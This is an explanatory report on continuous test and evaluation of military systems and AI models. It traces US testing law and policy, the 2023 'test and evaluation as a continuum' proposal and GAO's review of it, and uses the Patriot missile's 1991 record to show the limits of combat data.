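# Continuous test and evaluation of military AI, from development through service

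## How weapons are tested before fielding, and what continuous evaluation would change

Militaries use test and evaluation to find out whether a system works before troops depend on it. Testing produces data on how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluators judge those data against stated criteria. If a missile hits seven targets out of ten in a test, evaluators must judge whether seven is enough. In the United States, this work has traditionally built up to a few large events before fielding, the delivery of a system to units that will use it in real operations. Continuous evaluation starts at first design and continues while the system is in service. Two US defence officials gave the idea its current name in 2023, when they proposed treating test and evaluation "as a continuum". Continuous evaluation matters more now because software, including AI models, accounts for a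 growing share of what a weapon can do, and developers can change software in weeks or days.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire testing

In developmental testing, contractors and then government engineers look for faults and check the design against its requirements. In operational testing, government testers observe whether typical military users can carry out their mission with the system in realistic conditions. In live-fire testing, government testers attack a combat-ready system with the threats it would probably meet to see what it and its crew survive, or fire a weapon at realistic targets to see what it destroys.

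Each military department runs these tests through its own organisations. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two Pentagon offices that oversee the testing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation ("the operational testing office") oversees operational and live-fire testing. Congress created it in 1983, and it is independent of the developers. The operational test agencies of the Army, Navy and Air Force are also separate from the developers. Each answers to the head of its service rather than to the programme manager whose budget and schedule depend on the result.

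Operational testers mainly judge effectiveness and suitability. Effectiveness is how well a unit with the system can carry out its missions. Suitability is how well the unit can keep the system working in the field, which includes reliability, maintenance, safety and training. A truck that hauls its full load but breaks down every other day may be judged effective but not suitable. Testers assess people and equipment together for both qualities, which becomes important when software changes after a crew has learned to use it.

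### From contractor test to production decision

Major weapons are tested in a fairly fixed order. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a DoD instruction, sets binding rules for the whole department. Planning begins when the programme does. Contractors and government engineers test components, then subsystems, then prototypes. Operational testers may make an early assessment from design reviews, models and the first test data. They may make later assessments with pre-production equipment and trained units. The aim is for the programme manager to learn of serious problems while a redesign is still affordable. Live-fire testing also begins with components and works up to the complete system.

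The Pentagon then approves low-rate initial production, a limited batch that gives testers factory-built weapons for the initial operational test. Under section 4171 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, a major weapon may not go beyond low-rate production until that test is complete and the operational testing office has reported on it to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The contractor's employees may not take part in the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat, and a computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

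The initial operational test therefore informs one large decision, whether to build and field the system in quantity. Testers choose the conditions, sample size and measurements in advance to answer a stated question. If they lose required data, the test is incomplete unless the operational testing office waives the requirement. The office then reports its opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. Officials must by law wait for this report before going ahead with production, but they can go ahead even if it is unfavourable.

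Unfavourable reports are common. In fiscal 2025 the office (DOT&E) found 4 systems effective out of the 11 it could judge, and 3 suitable out of 13, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Over the previous nine years, it found 89 of 167 effective and 77 of 159 suitable. Eleven or thirteen systems are too few to establish a decline, but the longer record shows that about half of the systems judged fell short, wholly or in part, after their developers had finished most of the design.

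After the initial test, follow-on operational testing checks fixes, upgrades, new threats and conditions that the first test left out. Many systems instead take one of the Pentagon's quicker pathways for urgent needs, software or rapid prototypes, each with lighter or differently timed tests. In February 2026 the operational testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on one of these, the "middle tier" pathway, according to the Military Times article *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Reformers and their critics still use the full sequence as the standard for judging other approaches.

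### Why the tested system has to match the fielded one

Under the statute, the office's opinion concerns "the items or components actually tested". An army that buys two thousand vehicles after testing twelve is inferring that the rest will perform like those twelve. That inference holds only if the other vehicles are built like the tested ones and the units that receive them use them in conditions like those of the test.

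Much of the Pentagon's instruction is meant to ensure that test results predict how a weapon will perform in service. Test articles must be made with the parts, tools and manufacturing processes intended for full production, and must carry the software intended for it. Testers review any major change to the manufacturer's process in case it alters performance. Test conditions must include the terrain, climate, threats and supporting systems that the unit can expect to meet.

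This works tolerably well for hardware. Vehicles built late in a production run are much like the early ones, and when engineers change the design, they usually do it in a block with a name, a date and a testing budget. Even so, DOT&E judged the testing inadequate or only partly adequate in 10 of the 26 evaluations where it rated adequacy in fiscal 2025, and it lists "tested systems not being representative of fielded systems" among the causes.

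The US Navy updated a warship's combat software at sea in 2024. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, two of whom have headed the operational testing office, cite this example in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. They argue that testing methods built around fixed hardware cannot keep up with continuous updates, because after every change someone has to check both that the change works and that it has broken nothing else.

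### A model retrained every month

In an invented example, a small reconnaissance drone carries an image-recognition model that marks military trucks in its video, and a soldier reviews the marks. In January, testers fly it over a desert range with typical operators. They have ground truth, meaning they know independently of the model where every truck is. Trucks come into view 400 times and the model marks 360 of them, or 90 per cent. If the sightings are independent of one another, the true rate is between about 87 and 93 per cent, allowing for sampling error. The army fields this version, and the developers retrain the model once a month.

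For the February version, the developers add several thousand pictures of similar trucks in similar desert. Retraining can change any of the numerical weights that determine the model's output, so they can't identify any part of the model that the January test still covers. They therefore run the new version on the recorded January video, and it marks 361 of the 400 trucks, nearly the same total as before. However, it finds 15 trucks that the old version missed and misses 14 that the old version found, most of them under camouflage nets. The January test remains good evidence about the camera, the radio link and the screen, but it is weaker evidence about the crew, who learned on the old version that they could leave netted trucks to the model.

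In March commanders ask for a separate category for rocket launchers mounted on truck chassis. Of the 400 January sightings, 60 were launchers. Marking one of them as a "truck" counted as a hit in January but is now a mistake, so the 90 per cent figure no longer measures what commanders need to know. Testers can rescore the recordings under the new categories, and they find that the model labels 48 of the 60 launchers correctly. But nobody designed the January test to measure launchers, so the sample is small and the true rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 88 per cent.

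In April the developers add the January recordings to the training data to fix the remaining errors. The score on those recordings rises to 396 of 400, but it is now nearly worthless as evidence because the model has trained on the recordings used to test it. The April version has no independent score, although an earlier version did well.

In May the unit moves from the desert to a snow-covered forest, and nobody retrains the model. Even a perfect new desert test of the April version would be a poor guide to its performance in the forest, because branches hide vehicles, snow changes the contrast, and the opponent drives different trucks and puts out decoys. This is drift, a change in a system's inputs or surroundings after testing that makes earlier results a poor guide to present performance. Cold also drains batteries, so even the January findings about the drone itself need to be rechecked.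 The only finding that still holds without rechecking is that one version of the model marked 360 of 400 trucks on one range in one month.

The unit's own flights do produce new data. Suppose that in its first weeks in the forest the model marks 500 objects as trucks and the crews confirm 450. This 90 per cent is the share of marks that were right, whereas the 90 per cent measured in January was the share of trucks that the model found. The flight records can't show that second share because they omit any truck that both the model and the crew missed. To measure it again, someone would need an independent record of which trucks were there, for instance from searching the same forest with another sensor or parking friendly trucks in it.

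The Pentagon's instruction covers much of this. A modification, an observed loss of performance, a new environment, a new mission or a new threat can each be grounds for follow-on testing, and planners must make that testing "more dynamic" for AI systems. Testers must review earlier data that a later change in hardware or software may have invalidated. An assessment in support of early fielding covers only the theatre where the unit will use the system. The schedule is a harder problem, because the final test plan for a system under the operational testing office's oversight is due 30 days before the test starts, unless the parties agree on another date. If a new version came out every month, the one the testers planned for would be out of date by the time the test started.

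### Three meanings of "continuous"

People who call for continuous testing may be asking for any of three things, and a programme can have one without the others.

One is to test earlier. Testers join the programme while engineers are still choosing a design, help write testable requirements, and try out models and components long before the system is complete. The case for this is mostly economic, since a fault costs less to correct in a drawing than in a hundred finished aircraft. GAO recommends the practice, and found that Pentagon policy did not fully require it for the acquisition pathways that receive most of the funding. Early testing improves the system that reaches the initial operational test, but it does not solve the problem facing the drone unit in the forest.

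Another is to test more often. Software teams do this by running automated checks on every new version and giving users working releases every few weeks. It also means passing on results quickly. Air Force test officials told GAO that their findings had historically not reached programmes until someone signed the final report, which delayed repairs. Frequent testing would have caught the 14 newly missed trucks in February. But a team can test every release and still test it only before it goes out, in conditions the team chose and against recordings it already had.

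The last is to evaluate after fielding. Evaluators keep revising their judgement that a system is fit for use as the system, its surroundings and the enemy change. They can run further designed tests and also use operational data, the records that a system produces in real use, in conditions that no tester chose. DOT&E plans to use such data from the early releases of software products. The cases that follow are mainly about evaluation after fielding, because it is the only one of the three that deals with the forest. It is also the most contentious, because the people who supply the evidence may be those hurt if the system fails.

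Each case will raise two questions, the first of which is what counts as sufficient evidence. In the initial operational test, that evidence comes from a plan with a fixed sample, known conditions and ground truth. Critics may find this process slow, but they can inspect it. Operational data are far more plentiful but often lack all three. An evaluator who relies on them has to show what they measure, which version of the system produced them, and how far a result from one place or month applies to another.

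The other question is who may act on the evidence. Before full production, the law delays the decision to proceed until the test evidence is ready. Once the system is in service, there may be no set point at which someone must review new evidence and decide what to do. An analyst may establish that the drone's model now misses a third of the trucks in snow, but the drones will keep flying with that model until the finding reaches a decision authority, the person or office with legal power to field, restrict, update or withdraw the system.

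## The 2023 proposal to make testing a continuum

The continuum got its name from a ten-page paper in March 2023. Earlier writers had already made most of the paper's argument, and they had also described obstacles that it leaves out.

### Forerunners, 1998 to 2007

In 1998, a panel of the National Research Council, then the research arm of the US national academies, published *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, which has a section headed "Establishing a Continuum of Experimentation, Testing, Evaluation, and Reporting". The panel objected to treating the operational test as a final exam. The test came too late for engineers to fix faults cheaply, and the Pentagon almost never cancelled a weapon because of it. Testers can also rarely fire enough expensive missiles to support a clear pass or fail. The panel wanted small, realistic tests with typical users throughout development,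 and a shared archive of the results.

The panel illustrated the point with an invented ship-launched missile, the QZ5, which uses technology from an older land-based weapon that had trouble in cold, wet weather. Nobody has kept an archive, so the officer who designs the QZ5's operational test doesn't know this and doesn't test the missile in such weather. The test has only a 60 per cent chance of exposing the faults, a figure that nobody passes on to the decision makers, and it misses them. The navy buys the missile and then can't use it for 12 months while it is repaired. In the panel's alternative version, testers learn of the weakness from the archive and engineers correct it during development. The panel said that each of the QZ5's problems had happened to real systems.

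The archive was also meant to hold records from service, so that engineers could compare a weapon's performance in the field with predictions from tests and simulations. But the panel warned that such records can be less useful than test data, because nobody controls the conditions and collecting the data carefully is often extremely difficult. The panel also wanted the operational testing office to keep its independent judgement, however early testing started.

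By 2006 the Pentagon preferred to develop complex weapons in stages, fielding an early version while engineers worked on the next. The National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) considered what this meant for testing. Staged development makes field data more valuable, since crews who use one version can show engineers what to fix in the next. It also makes a full operational test at every stage impractical. The report proposed keeping full tests for major upgrades and relying between them on component tests, developmental tests and the judgement of engineers and users.

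The National Research Council committee had some evidence that developmental tests were too easy. Systems typically ran two to four times longer before their first failure in developmental tests than in operational ones. The committee attributed this partly to incentives. Reporting failures early can put a programme's funding at risk, so managers and contractors prefer tests in which the system is likely to do well. Programme managers also tend to move on after about three years, before the results of their decisions are known. The committee considered incentives perhaps the hardest obstacle to reform, and it found little sign that anyone was working on them systematically.

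Other writers of the period used the word "continuum" mainly to mean testing earlier. Tribble (2005), in *Interweaving Test and Evaluation throughout the Systems Engineering Process*, urged testers to push their work "to the left", towards the start of the schedule. Tribble, an analyst at a defence contractor, cited early assessments of Navy ships, including one of the LPD 17 amphibious ship that identified potential flaws such as choke points for people moving around and blind spots for its weapons. The paper covers the years of service in a single paragraph near the end.

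*A Continuum of Testing*, a 2007 conference talk by Jacobs, Gaver and colleagues, quantified the case for early testing. One co-author worked in the operational testing office. In their model, a fixed budget has to pay for tests, repairs and a stock of single-use weapons. Some design defects seldom show up in cheap early tests but do show up in expensive late ones. Testers repeat the early tests until a set number in a row reveal no defect, do the same with the late tests, and spend the remaining money on weapons.

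If an early test has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a hard-to-find defect, the best plan yields an average of 617 missions unspoiled by leftover defects. If more realistic early tests raise that chance to 15 per cent, the average rises to 726, even though each early test costs more. The best plan then requires five clean early tests in a row instead of two, but only three clean late tests instead of four. The exact gain depends on the costs and probabilities that Jacobs and colleagues chose. They listed effectiveness after fielding among their aims, but in their model testing stops before the military buys its stock.

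### What Collins and Senechal proposed

*Test and Evaluation as a Continuum* (Collins and Senechal, 2023) combined these ideas and linked them to digital engineering, the use of shared computer models and data throughout a system's life. Christopher Collins was executive director of the Pentagon's developmental testing office. Kenneth Senechal directed a similar effort, organised around missions, at the Naval Air Systems Command.

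Collins and Senechal's main complaint is that testing reveals problems too late. Only the operational testers, who come last, judge a system by how well it performs its mission rather than by its written requirements. A radar may meet every specification and still give a ship's crew too little warning to stop a real attack. If testers discover this just before fielding, the programme usually has no time or money set aside for a redesign. Managers then often cut functions or performance to meet the deadline. Collins and Senechal add that a process built from a few separate events doesn't account for AI systems that keep changing after delivery.

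Engineers often draw development as a V. The left side runs down from the mission to the design of individual parts, and the right side runs up from tests of those parts to tests of the whole system. Testers have traditionally worked on the right side. Under the continuum, they would start on the left side, while engineers are still making design choices, and work alongside the engineers from then on.

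The proposal lists three "attributes" of the testing itself. One is a focus on the mission from the start, so that even a contractor's test of a component provides some evidence of whether troops will succeed. Another is an evaluation framework, a plan that lists the decisions officials will face, the information each one needs, and the test or simulation that will supply it. Work on the framework would begin before the programme formally exists, and testers would keep updating it. The third, "enhanced test design", means choosing tests that fill the gaps in the framework and carrying results forward from one test to the next, for instance with Bayesian statistics, which update an estimate as new evidence arrives. It also means measuring whether troops trust an AI system to the right degree, because in combat they may have only an instant to decide whether to rely on it.

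Three "enablers" are supposed to make this possible. The first is test ranges that mix live equipment with simulators operated by people and with fully simulated forces, since no range can assemble every aircraft, ship and enemy that a modern system might meet. The second is a workforce that includes people who can build and check digital models. Collins and Senechal call the third, the model-based environment, the most critical. It is a store of models and data shared by engineers and testers. It would include a "digital thread", which links information about the system from the first analysis of its mission onwards. It could eventually include digital twins, which are computer models of particular fielded systems that engineers update with data from those systems.

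With these in place, the authors expect the Pentagon to replace its "design-build-test-fix-test" process with "model-test-validate-design-test". They say the new process is already in use, but the only example they cite is a 2021 press article.

### A minehunting boat goes through the loop

In this invented example, a navy wants an uncrewed boat that finds mines on the seabed. The boat must search a channel of six square kilometres within ten hours and find 95 per cent of the mines.

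Engineers first simulate a boat that searches 1.5 square kilometres an hour and finds 80 per cent of the mines on each pass. One pass takes four hours, so the boat has time for two. If the second pass finds 80 per cent of the mines that the first missed, the boat will find 96 per cent in all, just above the target.

The next test is cheap and takes place before anyone designs a hull. Testers fit an existing sonar to a hired boat and run it over 50 dummy mines. The first pass finds 40, as the model predicted. The second finds only 2 of the remaining 10, because most of them lie half buried in mud, where this sonar works poorly however many passes it makes. The two passes together find 42 of the 50 mines, or 84 per cent.

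Analysts then validate the model by comparing it with these measurements. It correctly predicted the results of a single pass but not of two, because it assumed that a mine missed on the first pass was as likely as any other to be found on the second. The analysts add mud to the model, and engineers use the corrected version to compare several remedies. They choose a lower-frequency sonar that reaches further into the seabed. The change costs little because nobody has built anything yet.

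Finally, the navy tests a prototype at another site. Sailors use it to search for 50 new dummy mines, and it finds 48. Simulations add storms and currents that didn't occur during the test.

Under the older process, the contractor would have built the boat first and checked it against a specification of 80 per cent per pass, which it would have met. The navy would probably have learned about the buried mines in the initial operational test, after paying for the first production boats.

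The loop has worked well here, but 50 mines are too few to show that the boat meets its target. It found 48, or 96 per cent, which is above the target, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 87 to 99 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the boat finds at least 95 per cent of mines, testers would need to see it find 59 in a row. The official responsible for accepting or rejecting the boat must still decide whether to pay for that test, accept weaker evidence, or rely on the simulations for the remaining evidence.

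### What the argument assumes

Collins and Senechal argue that testing against the mission earlier would reveal problems while they are still cheap to fix. This is plausible, and the 2006 reliability figures support it, but the two officials give no figures of their own on how often problems are found late or what that costs. Their case also depends on several assumptions they do not defend at length.

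One assumption is that the models will be good enough to guide a design. In the minehunting example, testers found the error because they could borrow a similar sonar and use a muddy seabed. A model of something wholly new can't be checked against a real counterpart, and it is least reliable at the start, when the continuum would rely on it most. Collins and Senechal recognize this difficulty, say that live tests remain necessary, and suggest scoring each model from 0 to 9 on a "Model Validation Level". The score depends on how closely the model matches reference data, how trustworthy those data are, and how much of the intended use they cover. Collins and Senechal don't say what score a model would need before an official could base a decision on it.

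They also assume that testers will be able to get the models, but contractors often build them and may treat them as their own property. Air Force officials told GAO that they had sometimes needed an extra year of negotiation to obtain data and models. Collins and Senechal call for a partnership with industry and new guidance on contracts, which would help future programmes more than those already under contract.

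The proposal's most doubtful assumption is that someone will act on early bad news. The Council's 2006 committee had explained why managers might not want to look for it, but none of the four challenges that Collins and Senechal list concerns incentives. GAO also explains the late discovery of problems differently. In its view, programmes often begin with unrealistic promises about cost, schedule and performance, and testing only exposes them. If GAO is right, early testing will help only when officials are willing to scale back the promises that won them funding.

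### The fielded system in the proposal

Collins and Senechal open by promising evaluation from the earliest analysis of a mission "through operations and sustainment", the years in which troops use and maintain a system, but they say little about those years. They suggest that digital twins might support a fielded system. One of the four challenges they list is that adaptive AI and frequently updated software will need repeated evaluation after fielding to remain trustworthy, but they offer no method for doing this. They don't specify which operational data evaluators should collect or how evaluators would obtain ground truth.

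Suppose the navy sends its minehunting boats, two years after fielding, to a rocky coast where the enemy has laid mines of a new shape. Each boat's digital twin can take in its speed, its battery wear and every object its sonar reports, but not the mines it passed over without detecting. The drone's flight records left out the trucks that nobody saw for the same reason. The navy could lay dummy mines on the rocky seabed and measure the miss rate again, but the proposal gives no guidance on when to do so.

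The proposal also does not specify who would decide what to do with the result. It describes giving "decision makers" better information at every stage, but it names no authority who would have to review a fielded system or could withdraw it. The continuum would supply evidence for many more decisions, but it would add no requirement comparable to the legal duty to wait for the operational testing office's report before full production.

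Each programme's evaluation framework would presumably set how much evidence is enough. That is reasonable in a short paper meant for every kind of system, since a minehunting boat and a payroll system need different thresholds. But it then matters who writes the framework. Current rules have developmental and operational testers draw up separate frameworks, and Collins and Senechal object that this keeps testing serial. A single framework would reduce duplicated work. It could also give the programme's own testers more influence over the standard that the independent testers apply, and Collins and Senechal don't explain how they would prevent that.

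### A new name and a guidebook

The Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation and Assessment later renamed the idea "developmental" test and evaluation as a continuum, which fits the office's authority over developmental but not operational testing. *developmental Test & Evaluation as a Continuum* describes the aim as a "campaign of learning" in which every wargame, experiment, simulation and test adds to a common body of data. A planning table, the "integrated decision support key", links each decision to the data it requires and the events that will produce them.

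The renamed version covers service more fully. The office's definition of developmental testing now includes testing "throughout operations and sustainment". However, its outline of the phases is narrower, extending testing beyond fielding "for systems that continue to evolve", such as learning systems and frequently updated software. Read literally, that wording would leave out the drone unit that moved from the desert to the forest, because its surroundings changed but its model did not.

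The idea also entered official guidance. The Department of Defense's *SW DT&E in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing software that developers release continually, has a section on the renamed continuum. The guidebook isn't binding, as an instruction would be.

### GAO's review of December 2025

From August 2023 to December 2025, GAO examined how the Pentagon was modernising its testing. It reported that the continuum was "not included in policy nor adopted in practice". An official in the research and engineering office told GAO that staff were still working out the continuum's principles, planning how to explain it to other testers, and looking for the first programmes to try it.

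GAO compared the binding policies of the Pentagon and the three military departments with practices it had earlier observed at leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins and digital threads, and ask users for feedback throughout. GAO also interviewed officials, visited one test organisation in each department, and read the plans of eight programmes, including the F-35 fighter, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle and the carrier Gerald R. Ford.

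Pentagon policy included some of these practices for software and urgent needs, but largely omitted them for major weapons. GAO found no evidence that any of the eight programmes had used the practices in testing. Officials in nearly half of the programmes said they hadn't asked testers for advice when writing their acquisition strategy, the overall plan for developing and buying the system. GAO acknowledged that eight programmes can't represent the whole department. But it had picked them partly because officials or documents suggested they might be using modern tools or test methods, which should have made it more likely to find some.

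Parts of the continuum were already in policy before 2023. A Department of the Air Force instruction that GAO reviewed describes testing as "an efficient continuum of integrated testing throughout the system life cycle". The Navy has a policy of planning tests around missions, which Collins and Senechal cite as an early form of their idea. But GAO found that policy lacked the framework as a whole and any requirement for major programmes to test in repeated cycles.

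GAO made 13 recommendations. In 12 of them, it asked each of four sets of officials to do the same three things: give testers a say in acquisition strategies, plan for repeated testing with digital twins and digital threads, and write agreements that set out how users will give feedback. In the last, it asked the Pentagon's acquisition office to require testers' advice in its own policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

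| Addressed to | Testers' say in acquisition strategy | Repeated testing with digital tools | Agreements on user feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's two testing offices | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Partly agreed |
| Air Force | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Army | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| Navy | Partly agreed | Partly agreed | Rejected |
| Pentagon acquisition office | Agreed | Not asked | Not asked |

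Some of this agreement may lead to little change. The Air Force accepted all three recommendations addressed to it but cited its existing policy as the answer to two of them. GAO had already reviewed that policy and judged it insufficient. The Pentagon replied that its testing policies lacked the authority to give testers a say in acquisition strategies until the acquisition office changed its own rules. The Navy also preferred to wait for that change. It rejected user agreements, saying its policy already has programmes consult fleet operators about missions and measures. GAO did not consider this a process for continuing feedback. The Pentagon also asked what the recommendations would cost or save, and GAO offered no estimate.

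All 13 recommendations concern development. If the Pentagon carried them all out, programmes would test earlier and more often, and engineers would hear more from users before delivery. But no one would have a new duty to check a system after fielding or to act on the results.

A draft revision of the developmental testing policy, which GAO saw, would go further by requiring a campaign of learning over the whole life of a capability. This would bring the continuum into binding rules for the first time. The Pentagon had not issued the revision by early April 2026, judging by the Defense Acquisition University's list of updates, the *Policies and Guides Change Log*. *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual from the renamed Department of War that took effect that February, still cites the 2020 testing instruction as its authority.

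## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003: what combat data can and cannot show

Collins and Senechal want evaluation to continue while troops use a system, but they don't explain how evaluators would learn from that use. After crews used the US Army's Patriot air-defence system against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991 and 2003, investigators tried to establish from the combat records how well it had worked.

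Engineers designed Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe. A battery has a radar, a control station with a computer, and usually eight launchers. The designers expected a battery to run in one place for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection. In the late 1980s the Army adapted Patriot to stop short-range ballistic missiles, first with new software and then with a new fuse and warhead. Hildreth (1992) told Congress in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* that, according to the Army, the new interceptor had succeeded in every engineering test against missile targets. But Iraq's Al-Hussein, a Soviet Scud with longer fuel tanks and a lighter warhead, flew faster than the missiles the Army had prepared for, and it usually broke up on the way down.

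### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, which protected the nearby air base, never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to an arithmetic error in the battery's computer.

When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. It then processes only the radar signals from a small area around that point, called the "range gate". If the object appears inside the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer does not find the object.

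Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so it reached 36,000 after an hour. To predict a target's position, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, and it had only 24 binary digits for the result. Binary notation cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimal cannot express one third. The computer dropped the digits that didn't fit, and GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds on each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the loss came to about a third of a second, in which time a Scud travels several hundred metres.

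| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of 2 kilometres a second. Elsewhere in the report, GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles an hour, about 1.7 kilometres a second, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so at either speed the Scud was far outside the gate.

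Two weeks earlier, on 11 February, the Army's Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, had received evidence of the fault in recordings from batteries under Israeli command. After eight hours of running, the gate had shifted by 20 per cent. Project officials told GAO that Patriot can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent. Since the error grows in proportion to running time, a battery would reach that point after 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, but they didn't use the Israeli data to work out this limit. They assumed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, didn't run their systems for eight hours at a time.

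The office released the corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. According to GAO, the new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because transport was hard to arrange in wartime. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents that put the software tape in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to reach the battery after arriving in the country.

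A simple test that left one battery switched on for a day could have found this error. Nobody had seen a reason to run one, because the system's users were supposed to keep moving. Combat showed that this assumption was wrong when they stayed in place to guard cities and bases in Saudi Arabia and Israel. The Army later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after the system has been running for a long time.

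### How many Scuds did Patriot stop in 1991?

On 18 January 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf, the US commander, announced that a Patriot had destroyed a Scud over Dhahran. The crew had fired at a false alarm. The Pentagon later admitted that Iraq had fired no Scud at the area until 20 January, according to NTI, a non-profit group concerned with weapons of mass destruction.

Later claims covered the whole war. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*, Schwarzkopf at one point put the record at 33 out of 33 and President Bush put it at 41 out of 42. The Army lowered its estimate of the overall success rate from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) traced these revisions for a panel of the American Physical Society. The last figure represents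 26 successes against about 44 Scuds. The Army believed that Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead in 22 of these, and had diverted the warhead or weakened its explosion in the other four.

The Army had high confidence in only about 11 of the warhead kills, or 25 per cent of the engagements. The deputy project manager told GAO that "high confidence" meant only that the scorers were surer of these cases than of the others. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), an audit of these cases, found strong evidence of a warhead kill in about 9 per cent of the engagements, or roughly four Scuds. Such evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar tracks in which a Scud slowed sharply amid debris. The evidence for the other 16 per cent was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. GAO concluded that the Army had not collected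 the data needed to establish any success rate, so the 9 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often Patriot stopped a Scud.

Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable recorders existed, but US commanders refused to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Lewis and Postol (1993), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, report in *Video evidence on the effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* that recorders were running in only three of about 47 engagements. Crews could also print tracking data, but only by pressing a button at the right moment while under attack. Hildreth found such printouts for only about a fifth of the warhead kills the Army claimed.

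The Army therefore lacked ground truth about the warheads and used several substitutes. One was the "probable kill" signal on the crew's display, which appeared when an interceptor exploded about where and when the computer expected. The computer would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance at which the explosion was likely to destroy a warhead.

The Army also used a spreadsheet that one officer had compiled from telephone calls to keep colleagues informed. The officer told GAO that he had never meant it as an analysis. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), testimony given for GAO five months before the audit, describes several cases in which crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. Hildreth cites an earlier case to show how unreliable memories of combat can be. After the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian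 airliner in 1988, the ship's officers misremembered whether the airliner had been climbing or descending, and only the ship's radar tapes established the truth.

The most consequential substitute was damage on the ground. If nobody reported warhead damage, the Army took this as proof that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. But some units never looked for damage, and many Scuds would have come down in desert or sea. The main damage study covered about a third of the Saudi engagements and relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days in the country. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, when soldiers had often filled the crater and removed the debris. His draft misidentified a fuel tank in one photograph as a disabled warhead.

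The Army also needed a comparison with Scuds that no Patriot had engaged. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, found that some of these Scuds had broken up in flight and landed with warheads that failed to explode or only partly burned. When a Patriot had been fired at a Scud, the Army treated the same signs as crucial evidence of a kill.

The dispute was also about what counted as a success. The project manager counted a diverted warhead as a success and ignored damage from falling fuel tanks, whereas an Israeli assessment counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

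Lewis and Postol looked for independent evidence in television footage. A Scud at high altitude moves about 70 metres in the thirtieth of a second between video pictures. A Patriot has to explode within 5 to 10 metres of the warhead, so the footage can't confirm a hit, but it can reveal a wide miss. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap between the explosion and the Scud was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between pictures. They found no warhead kills in the 27 to 29 engagements they could score.

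Peter Zimmerman, a critic of this method, told Congress that video frames always show the explosion late, so a clean interception looks like a miss. Sullivan's panel checked the geometry and found that this effect could account for at most the movement between one frame and the next, which was too little to explain the gaps. It also found that the two sets of results could not both be right, even if Patriot had stopped every Scud that nobody filmed. With the Army's 59 per cent success rate, there would have been only 18 failures in the whole war, but Lewis and Postol counted at least 26 on film. The panel had not made its own measurements of the footage and wanted someone to combine the footage with the Army's secret data.

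Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. They and Zimmerman disputed many of the panel's findings but agreed almost completely with its general lessons. One of these was that a weapon's programme office and manufacturer should not be the only ones to study how it performs in a war. The Patriot programme office and Raytheon had done the official analysis together in 1991, and by April 1992 the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its part.

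### Misses that nobody records

The invented reconnaissance drone from the first section shows how much unseen failures can distort a detection rate. Suppose the unit logs 190 trucks in one month that the model marked and 30 that it missed but a soldier noticed. The detection rate from the log is 190 out of 220, or 86 per cent.

Now suppose the soldiers also overlooked a third of everything the model missed. The 30 logged misses are then two thirds of the total, so the model missed 45, and its true rate is 190 out of 235, or 81 per cent. If the soldiers overlooked half, the rate would be 76 per cent. The log is identical in each case, so nobody can tell from it which rate is right.

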